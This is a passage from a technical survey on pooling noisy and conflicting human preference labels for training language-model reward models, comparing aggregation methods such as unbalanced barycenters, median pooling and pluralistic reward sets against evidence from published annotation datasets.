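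The method assumes that people are paying attention, and it could perform very poorly if they aren't. For b = 1.25, its formula gives a choice made in 0.1 time units about 25 times the weight of one made in a full unit, so a quick, careless click would count as an extremely strong preference. Random clicks would cancel out on average, but they would make the estimate much noisier.

A safer screening rule compares the time an annotator takes with the length of the text. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes over two minutes, so a choice made in five seconds is suspicious however strong the preference.

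### Training on conflicting preferences

A developer can also preserve annotators' disagreement in the training labels. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts each comparison into a range of preference strengths. For example, "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8, with a core value of 0.7. The method starts from the median answer and repeatedly reweights annotators by their distance from the consensus, giving no weight to those beyond a cutoff. A second averaging step includes all annotators again, ordered by closeness to the consensus. The result, a probability μ that A is better, serves as a soft label in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

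The cutoff depends on the typical spread of the annotators' distances. If three of five people give identical answers, the typical spread is zero, and the formula gives the other two no weight in the first step, even if they disagree only slightly. Short lists of labels are therefore a problem for this method too, because they make identical answers more likely.

*FGD-Align* reports better accuracy than several DPO variants and other aggregation methods, and more suitable uncertainty on contested pairs. Its uncertainty score rewards predictions close to 0.5 whenever annotators disagree strongly, which is sensible for an even split but not for a 70–30 one. The method reduces the effect of careless labels without identifying who gave them.

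### Choosing a method

| Method | Data and settings | Faults it handles best | Distances between answers | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Many labels per known annotator | Random clicking, straightlining, reversal | Learned from errors | Assumes one correct label |
| Median or Huber cost | At least three labels per item; c for Huber | Distant errors by a minority | Used | One compromise for single ratings |
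| Trimming or truncation | Several labels per item; a share or cap | Distant errors | Used | Distant answers dropped, unless there are several centres |
| Semi-unbalanced barycenter | Repeated answers per annotator; τ | Slips, some random clicking | Used | Some disagreement kept |
| Two-sided barycenter | Several labels per item; τ | Distant errors | Used | Distant answers reduced, or nearly ignored with a single-answer consensus |
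| Gold questions | Expert answers | All five patterns, if the test covers them | Optional | Experts must supply a distribution |
| Soft-label training | Several labels per pair | Scattered errors, which it softens | Used if labels record strength | Kept as uncertainty |

I see little reason to use an unbalanced barycenter for pairwise choices, because they have no distances to exploit and a developer can sharpen vote shares directly with temperature scaling. If annotators have long records and most items have a clear answer, an error model is better because it can use reversed labels and ignore annotators who give the same answer every time. If the developer needs only one robust number per item, a median or a Huber cost is easier to explain and compute.

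An unbalanced barycenter is most promising when annotators' records are short, the distances between answers are meaningful, and training uses the whole distribution. For example, harm categories might be arranged in a tree, with most annotators choosing neighbouring categories and a few choosing remote ones. The two-sided version could merge the neighbours while keeping a reduced share for the remote answers. If each person gives repeated answers, the semi-unbalanced version could reduce the influence of slips without lowering anyone's overall weight. Because the median and the Huber cost are easier to tune, either version should first beat them on held-out items, including contested ones.

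## Where real feedback departs from the noise model

An unbalanced barycenter can only improve on the mean or the median if distance from the consensus is a good sign that an answer is bad. For that, feedback has to meet four conditions:

- Most answers to an item are sound.
- Bad answers are far from the consensus in ground cost.
- Annotators make their mistakes independently of one another.
- There are enough answers to estimate each distribution.

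Published data support the first condition fairly well, but the other three often fail.

### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

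Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. Ignoring ties, they repeat a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. If three such people share a favourite, the majority picks it 90% of the time. For slight preferences, p is 0.71, and the majority picks the favourite 79% of the time.

The researchers also discarded 151 of their 972 original judgments, or 16%, for failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs and other abnormal behaviour. Careless judgments thus seem common enough to matter but far from a majority.

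Even within one sitting, people aren't perfectly consistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people both scored and ranked four chatbots. The chatbot a person scored highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Annotators can give steadier answers to simpler questions and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even though the responses appeared in the opposite order. But the annotators agreed poorly with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's α of only 0.329 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

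### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers developers pool aren't preferences at all. They looked for evidence in two public datasets:

- *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 scored replies from 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and various chatbots. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100, without seeing the numbers.
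- Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had dealt with. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
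| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These percentages aren't error rates, because in 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the person scored two different replies, which may have deserved different scores. The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs the researchers include. A robustness check with a wider pool found 55% of pairs inconsistent.

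The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. One of the researchers judged that the other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, 29% of the rating differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. One person rated the harm of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and that of a reworded version at 0.

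### Four kinds of response

The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where a person's scores for the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
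| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the person's reading of it went wrong | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

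The researchers picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset. To sort the cases, they had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Someone who gives a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no opinion, or may be clicking carelessly. A greeting could also get a low score because a better one appeared next to it, since PRISM participants scored up to four replies side by side.

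An answer that doesn't reflect an opinion may not look like an outlier. The three scores for the greeting convert to 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Suppose the consensus is 4 and τ = 1. Two-sided pooling then gives the 1 a weight of 0.01 and the 3 and the 5 a weight of 0.61 each. If the developer asks this person only once, the answer has a two-in-three chance of keeping more than half its weight.

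People with no opinion also have reasons to choose unremarkable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which respondents without an opinion answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A middling score serves both purposes and is often close to the consensus.

### Inconsistent annotators rate harm lower

In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. Averaging over enough people would remove random scatter, but it would not remove this bias.

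To measure each annotator's inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of the same number of that annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with the annotator's average harm rating. Annotators with below-median ratios rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the rest.

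According to the paper's detailed analysis, this number is the gap in mean ratings between the two halves, though the summary describes it as the shift in mean ratings after filtering out inconsistent annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

According to the summary, filtering also flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To test this, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and draws from the inconsistent half flipped it for 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers had also deliberately chosen borderline prompts, with 64% from the middle three of eleven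 harm levels, so labels flip more easily here than in an ordinary dataset.

A high ratio can also come from careful rating, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who rates five prompts on one theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to their severity may have a ratio near 1, while someone who gives all five a 90 because of the topic has a ratio of 0. Filtering out high ratios would then remove the more attentive annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

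An unbalanced barycenter responds more to the size of the lean than to its cause. A gap of 13.2 points is about half a step on a five-point scale. With τ = 1, two-sided pooling reduces the pull of an answer half a step from the consensus by only about 13%. Lowering τ enough to discount such answers would also discount most sincere differences of opinion.

### Labels that software flags as noisy

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of noisy labels in five public preference datasets.

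| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, software that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so they aren't measured human error rates. Cleanlab can flag correct labels if the model is weak, and it can miss wrong ones if the model has learned a widespread mistake.

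The figure for SHP, which derives preferences from Reddit votes, probably reflects votes that depend on things the model can't predict from the text. It is hard to believe as an error rate, because it would mean that about 96% of the labels were no better than random clicks.

A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that people agree. HelpSteer has only one annotator per response, so its labels can't show whether annotators would have disagreed. In HelpSteer2, which has several ratings per response, annotators disagreed about which response was better in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

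Pan and colleagues use the estimates to set κ, which would keep 98.6% of the labels for PKU-SafeRLHF but only 52% for SHP. If the flags mostly mark labels that are hard to predict, training on SHP would discard nearly half the data for being difficult.

### Disagreement depends on the item

The simplest noise models give every item the same chance of a wrong label. Pan and colleagues instead let this chance depend on the prompt and response, because people disagree more when these are complex or ambiguous.

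*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected judgments from three experts on each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. In PluriHarms, people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range.

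Keeping the same share of labels on every item works badly when some items have more faulty labels than others. Suppose 5% of the labels are faulty on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones, with equally many items of each kind. The average is 20%, so a developer might keep 80% of the labels on every item. Even if the method always removed faulty labels first, it would also discard 15% of the labels on clear items, all of them sound. On ambiguous items, it would keep faulty labels equal to 15% of the original total.

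In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 response pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

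| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
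| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |

The row for mistakes refers to mistakes by the chatbot, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but their categories don't include carelessness. If someone clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. The study therefore shows that most disagreements have a plausible explanation other than carelessness, but it doesn't show how many come from careless clicks.

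Someone who dislikes long answers may rate a correct but wordy response 2 when others rate it 5. The transport cost of that gap is the same as if the 2 were a random click, which also affects the choice of ground cost.

### One label per person

When each person gives only one answer, relaxing the annotators' marginals has no effect on the result, so semi-unbalanced pooling gives the ordinary barycenter at every τ. For a choice between two options, both methods are the same as majority vote.

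Split votes are common. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people labelled each item with one of four possible answers. All three agreed on 39% of the items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. With unit cost, semi-unbalanced pooling would give the majority answer a probability of 1 when only two people agreed, the same as when all three did, and would produce a tie when all three differed.

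Asking each person the same question a few times wouldn't solve the problem. An annotator who picks their favourite with probability 0.8 gives the same answer three times in a row 52% of the time, so about half of such annotators would appear completely certain, leaving semi-unbalanced pooling nothing to reweight.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items to check consistency, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. This screens annotators cheaply, but it leaves at least 92% of the items with only one answer per person. Repeating every item once would double the budget.

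Estimating the spread of opinion across people also takes more labels than developers usually buy. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of annotator polarization became reasonably reliable with about 20 annotators per item and improved little after that. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item for comparing AI systems rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, when the analysis tracked each rater's habits across items.

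### Who rates which items

Many datasets don't record who gave each label. Kirk and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena lack stable user identifiers. Without them, a developer can't compile an annotator's histogram, estimate their error rates or lower the weight of someone with a poor record. Echenique and colleagues add that when anonymous people have different tastes, a developer can't identify the group's average preference from their binary choices, however many they collect, because such choices don't show how strongly each person feels.

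PRISM identifies its participants, but each wrote their own prompts, so most replies have a score from only one person and there is nothing to pool. In PluriHarms, 100 identified people rated every prompt. That makes it a good candidate for a first test of unbalanced barycenters, although nobody rated the same prompt twice.

Most commercial labelling falls between these extremes, with different teams working on different batches. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that separate groups of raters add batch-specific behaviour, which increases the variance of the whole dataset. Suppose a lenient team gives response X three 4s when it deserves a 3, and a strict team gives response Y three 3s when it deserves a 4. The ratings within each team are identical, so the mean, the median and every barycenter rank X above Y. Having both teams rate some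 of the same items would reveal the difference in strictness.

### Mistakes with a common cause

Majority vote and Dawid–Skene assume that annotators err independently, and Singer and colleagues build the same assumption into their theory. If the errors of any two annotators instead have a correlation of ρ, averaging K ratings is only as good as averaging

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five annotators are worth 2.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 4.8.

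Knowing how reliable each annotator is doesn't correct for mistakes that annotators share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. A pooling rule that uses each annotator's exact error rates but assumes their errors are independent picks the wrong label there.

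The wording of a question can shift everyone's answers together. In PluriHarms, the average harm rating was 79.6 for one version of the reactor request and 64.7 for the other. Two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software had almost the same average, 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Recruiting more annotators would help on the software question, because individual inconsistencies largely cancelled out, but the average on the reactor question would still depend on the wording no matter how many people answered. Instructions can have the same effect. If the guidelines ask for "helpful" responses, some annotators may look for information and others for emotional support. Each group can be perfectly consistent, so repeating items wouldn't reveal the problem.

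The order of the answers has a smaller effect on people. Kirk and colleagues showed four chatbots in random positions, and the one in the last position ranked first 28.6% of the time instead of the expected 25%. If all annotators see the same order, they share this bias and pooling preserves it. Shuffling the order separately for each person spreads the bias evenly over the responses.

Shuffling doesn't remove the effects of features of the response itself. In the same experiment, every extra 100 characters raised a response's odds of ranking first by 15%, and every extra point on a sycophancy score raised them by 18%. If a developer regards flattery as a flaw, many annotators make the same mistake, and an unbalanced barycenter may discount the few who mark flattery down.

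AI assistance is another shared source of error, since annotators who paste their tasks into the same chatbot get the same wrong answers. Because these annotators agree with each other, two-sided pooling gives them high weights. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) examined a way to detect this. The developer labels the items with a chatbot, then measures how much two annotators agree beyond what the chatbot's labels explain. On the subjective tasks in the study, this extra agreement was consistently weaker between a person and an AI than between two people, provided that the AI was the same model the developer had used. In practice, the developer would have to guess which chatbot the annotators were using.

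## When the outlying answer is a sincere minority view

Suppose five people rate a chatbot's advice on painkillers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. The 1 comes from a nurse who noticed that the suggested dose is dangerous. Two-sided pooling with τ = 1 and a single-answer consensus gives her rating a weight of 0.006, the same weight it would give an annotator who clicked 1 without reading, because both ratings are equally far from the consensus.

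In this example the minority is right. In other cases nobody is wrong, as when a joke amuses most annotators but insults one annotator's community. Either way, giving less weight to the distant rating loses information the developer would want.

### How much of a minority survives pooling

The loss is clearest in pairwise choices. For very small τ, the two-option formula derived earlier squares each side's share and rescales the results. The table gives the pooled split between options A and B.

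| Annotators' votes | Linear pooling | Two-sided, τ near 0 | Two-sided, τ = 0.5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 60:40 | 69:31 | 75:25 | 100:0 |
| 70:30 | 70:30 | 84:16 | 95:5 | 100:0 |
| 80:20 | 80:20 | 94:6 | 100:0 | 100:0 |
| 90:10 | 90:10 | 99:1 | 100:0 | 100:0 |

When τ is near 0, smaller minorities lose a larger fraction of their share. A 40% minority loses about a quarter of its share, while a 10% minority loses 88%.

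Random clicking would justify a much smaller correction than two-sided pooling makes. Suppose a fifth of the annotators click at random and the rest split 70:30, so the votes come out at 66:34. A developer who knows the rate of random clicking can subtract 10 points from each side and rescale, which restores 70:30. Two-sided pooling turns the same votes into 79:21. Pooling is more accurate when the careful annotators all agree, since their 100:0 becomes 90:10 in the votes and 99:1 after pooling.

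Discounting can also enlarge a bias that most annotators share. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that majority vote can accumulate such biases in small crowds. Suppose each of five annotators flags a harmless comment as toxic 60% of the time if the comment mentions a minority group and 50% of the time otherwise. Linear pooling preserves this 10-point gap, majority vote widens it to 18 points, and two-sided pooling with a very small τ widens it to 14.

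The paper's correction, FairCrowd, shifts the decision threshold for each category of items until the rates of positive labels are nearly equal. To use it, the developer must know which items mention the group. Equal rates are a sensible goal only if the two categories deserve positive labels equally often.

### The case for discounting

A standard reward model gives each response one score, and a chatbot usually sends one reply, so a developer needs a single target at some point. Builders of preference datasets have often treated agreement as a sign of quality. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes datasets whose builders gave annotators strict rubrics. The builders of one widely used set of summary comparisons kept only annotators who agreed closely enough with the researchers' answers.

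Discounting clearly helps when the outlying labels are errors, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels. There is also some evidence that dissenting annotators are less sure of themselves. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses before choosing. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more, which the paper interprets as indecision. But two responses of nearly equal quality would produce both indecision and disagreement, even among careful readers.

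Sincere views can also be extreme. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want models to reflect the spread of human preferences, but they worry that a model reproducing every viewpoint could endorse behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They also accept that people may agree enough on goals such as safety for a single standard to make sense.

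### The case against discounting

The most direct evidence against discounting outlying answers comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. Each response had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases. They then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

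| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that the disagreement developers call noise is informative and may be an essential safety signal. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since keeping every rating supplies more examples and requiring full agreement removes most of them. Comparing the mean with majority vote is cleaner because each gives one label per item, and the mean still reduced toxicity 45% more. The study did not test an unbalanced barycenter, but the ordinary mean gives distant ratings full weight, so its good result is evidence against discounting them.

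Some of the disagreement in the same data is between demographic groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. If one of these groups is a small minority among the annotators, a method that discounts distant ratings will tend to discount its members' ratings.

*Hidden Consensus* raises a different objection, that several responses can be acceptable at once. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept as many responses as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, meaning two or more of the three people. The response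 in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support in 73.

The 79% can't show that people recognised distinct valid viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so independently and at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The written reasons are better evidence. One participant, for example, accepted an answer because it explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult. The sample is small, though, and the researchers chose prompts on which Malaysians were likely to differ.

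The objection to forced choices doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If all three people accept both dates but must choose one, two might pick 1957 and one 1963. Two-sided pooling with a very small τ then gives 1963 a 20% probability, although nobody objected to it. A developer can avoid this by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable and pooling the answers for each response separately.

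### Using repeated items before discounting anyone

No pooling rule can distinguish noise from sincere disagreement using only anonymous votes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for choices between two responses. A vote for A scores +1 and a vote for B scores −1. Each annotator has an average score over many hypothetical repetitions of the choice, and the variance of these averages across annotators, V, measures stable disagreement. A 70:30 split is compatible with every value of V from 0 to 0.84. V is 0 if every annotator picks A at random 70% of the time, and 0.84 if 70% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B.

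Asking the same people again resolves the ambiguity, because

V = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves).

With a 70:30 split, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If people also contradict themselves 42% of the time, V is 0 and the disagreement is noise. If they never contradict themselves, V is 0.84 and the disagreement is sincere. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, V is 0.44 and the disagreement is partly noise and partly sincere.

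Even with repeated votes, a developer can't tell how many people had no preference and chose only because the form required it, unless the form includes a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting more information or abstaining when many people choose that option, personalising the model when V is high, and removing noise when both V and the share choosing "no preference" are low.

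Their guarantee requires far more data than developers usually have. To ensure the right action for one comparison with 95% confidence, when both quantities are at least 0.1 from their thresholds, it requires about 61,000 single votes, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 votes with the extra option. Their simulations needed only 512 single votes and at most 64 of each other kind, but that is still far more than the three to five labels an item might have. A developer could instead average the formula over all items on a topic. This would show how much of the disagreement on that topic is stable, but not which items it affects.

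The developer can also use repeated questions to weight annotators, lowering the weight of people who often contradict themselves and keeping full weight for someone who consistently gives unusual answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad annotators in PluriHarms, only a continuous range of inconsistency, so gradual weights make more sense than a cutoff. This approach protects a consistent minority, but straightliners and scale reversers are consistent too, so the developer still needs gold questions to catch them.

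### Sending unmatched mass to a reviewer

Unbalanced transport can help a developer find disagreement even if they don't use its consensus. Each annotator's plan leaves some mass unmatched, and an item's score is the average unmatched mass across its annotators. With τ = 1 and a single-answer consensus, the score is 27% for the ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1, and 32% for the contested ratings 2, 4, 5 and 5. The developer can use the score to pick out both items for review, but not to tell which one contains a careless rating.

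A reviewer could then collect five more ratings. If a fifth of all careful people would rate the response 1, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the new ratings is a 1. If only 2% would, the chance is 10%. Another 1 is good evidence of a real minority view, but not getting one is only weak evidence against it.

More ratings wouldn't help in the nurse's case, because most people would miss the same mistake in the dose. Asking the dissenting annotator for a reason would help, and it costs less than collecting five ratings. Review becomes expensive when disagreement is common. In Ali and colleagues' data, a rule that flagged every disagreement would have sent 85% of the items to a reviewer.

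### One barycenter per group

If minority views belong to identifiable groups, the developer can pool each group separately. Suppose eight annotators from one group rate a joke 4, while three from another rate it 1, 1 and 4, where the 4 is a random click. Two-sided pooling within the second group gives about 1.02, which keeps the group's low rating and removes almost all of the click's effect.

The developer still has to combine the groups, and a second two-sided barycenter would undo the benefit of grouping. If a group with 20% of the weight rates the joke 1 and the majority rates it 4, the group would keep only 5.9% of the weight in a spread-out consensus, like the lone straightliner in the earlier example. Linear pooling would preserve the group's 20%, and keeping the two results separate avoids the problem.

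Small groups need deliberate recruitment. If a group makes up 10% of the annotators and five randomly chosen annotators rate each item, only 41% of items have any rating from the group, and fewer than 1% have the three ratings from it needed to outvote a careless one.

Demographic categories are also a rough guide to opinion. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which uses demographic quotas to make feedback more representative, warns that quotas are imperfect proxies for values and can miss important viewpoints. Agreement about toxicity was low within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared (Krippendorff's α of 0.33 to 0.44), so a separate barycenter for women or for conservatives would still discount many members of that group.

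When the groups are unknown, a developer can try to infer them. PAL learns several typical preference profiles and describes each annotator as a mixture of them. When Chen and colleagues created two groups with opposite tastes in image colours, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared profile. On real comparisons of summaries, using five profiles instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict rubrics had removed most of the differences between annotators from such datasets. PAL also requires a record of who gave each answer, and in simulations with too few answers per person, extra profiles made its predictions worse.

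### Combining groups in federated training

In federated training, each group keeps its feedback private and sends the developer only a score for each response. The developer must then merge these scores into one reward. The mean gives every group equal weight, while the minimum uses only the score of the least satisfied group.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared these rules on survey questions, with countries as the groups, along with the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups on which the model has done badly. When the model was trained with a Wasserstein reward to predict the distribution of a country's answers, the mean, the minimum and the adaptive rule all had an average error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06. The maximum had a lower average error, 0.03,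 but a higher worst-country error, 0.07. When the model was trained with a ranking score to rank the answers, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for the mean, but the mean scored higher for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested a revised adaptive rule on three small language models. If two groups have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the rule gives them weights of 27% and 73%. The table shows some of the results, with the average score over groups first and the worst group's score second. Higher scores are better.

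| Groups and task | Model | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predicting answer shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, predicting answer shares | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking answers | Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| US groups, predicting answer shares | Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
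| US groups, ranking answers | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

The adaptive rule usually did best on both measures, and its largest gain over the mean for the worst group was 28%. But the minimum did better for the worst US group in the last row, and it also had a higher average than the adaptive rule (0.823 compared with 0.780) when Qwen3-0.6B predicted US groups' answers.

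These experiments suggest that a developer can often help the worst-served group without lowering the average. But the groups were known in advance, and the target answers were another model's predictions of each group's opinions, so no careless annotators took part. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that are far from the model's current answers, which is the opposite of what an unbalanced barycenter does. If a group's feedback were mostly random clicks, the model would match it poorly and the rule would keep raising that group's weight.

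### Reward models that keep the split

Halpern and colleagues represent both the majority and the minority by training several reward models and giving each a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher and the rest should score B higher. The developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model and then present several answers, let users choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

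The method needs several votes per pair but no annotator identities or predefined groups. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in general (NP-hard), so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. They tested up to eight models on four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Two to four were enough to beat the best possible result for a single reward model that always predicts the majority choice. Such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70:30 pair. This standard is fairly easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can also express a probability of 70%.

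Extreme viewpoints could still end up in the set. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. But the theorem offers little protection at realistic levels of disagreement. In HelpSteer2, an average of 26% of annotators vote against the majority. With a calibration error of 0.01, the theorem's upper limit on the combined weight of the outliers it covers is still at least two thirds of the total.

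A calibrated set of reward models also reproduces careless votes. If everyone who reads the responses prefers A but a fifth of the annotators click at random, A gets 90% of the votes and B gets 10%, so reward models with a tenth of the weight will learn to prefer B. The developer therefore has to screen annotators or correct the vote shares before training.
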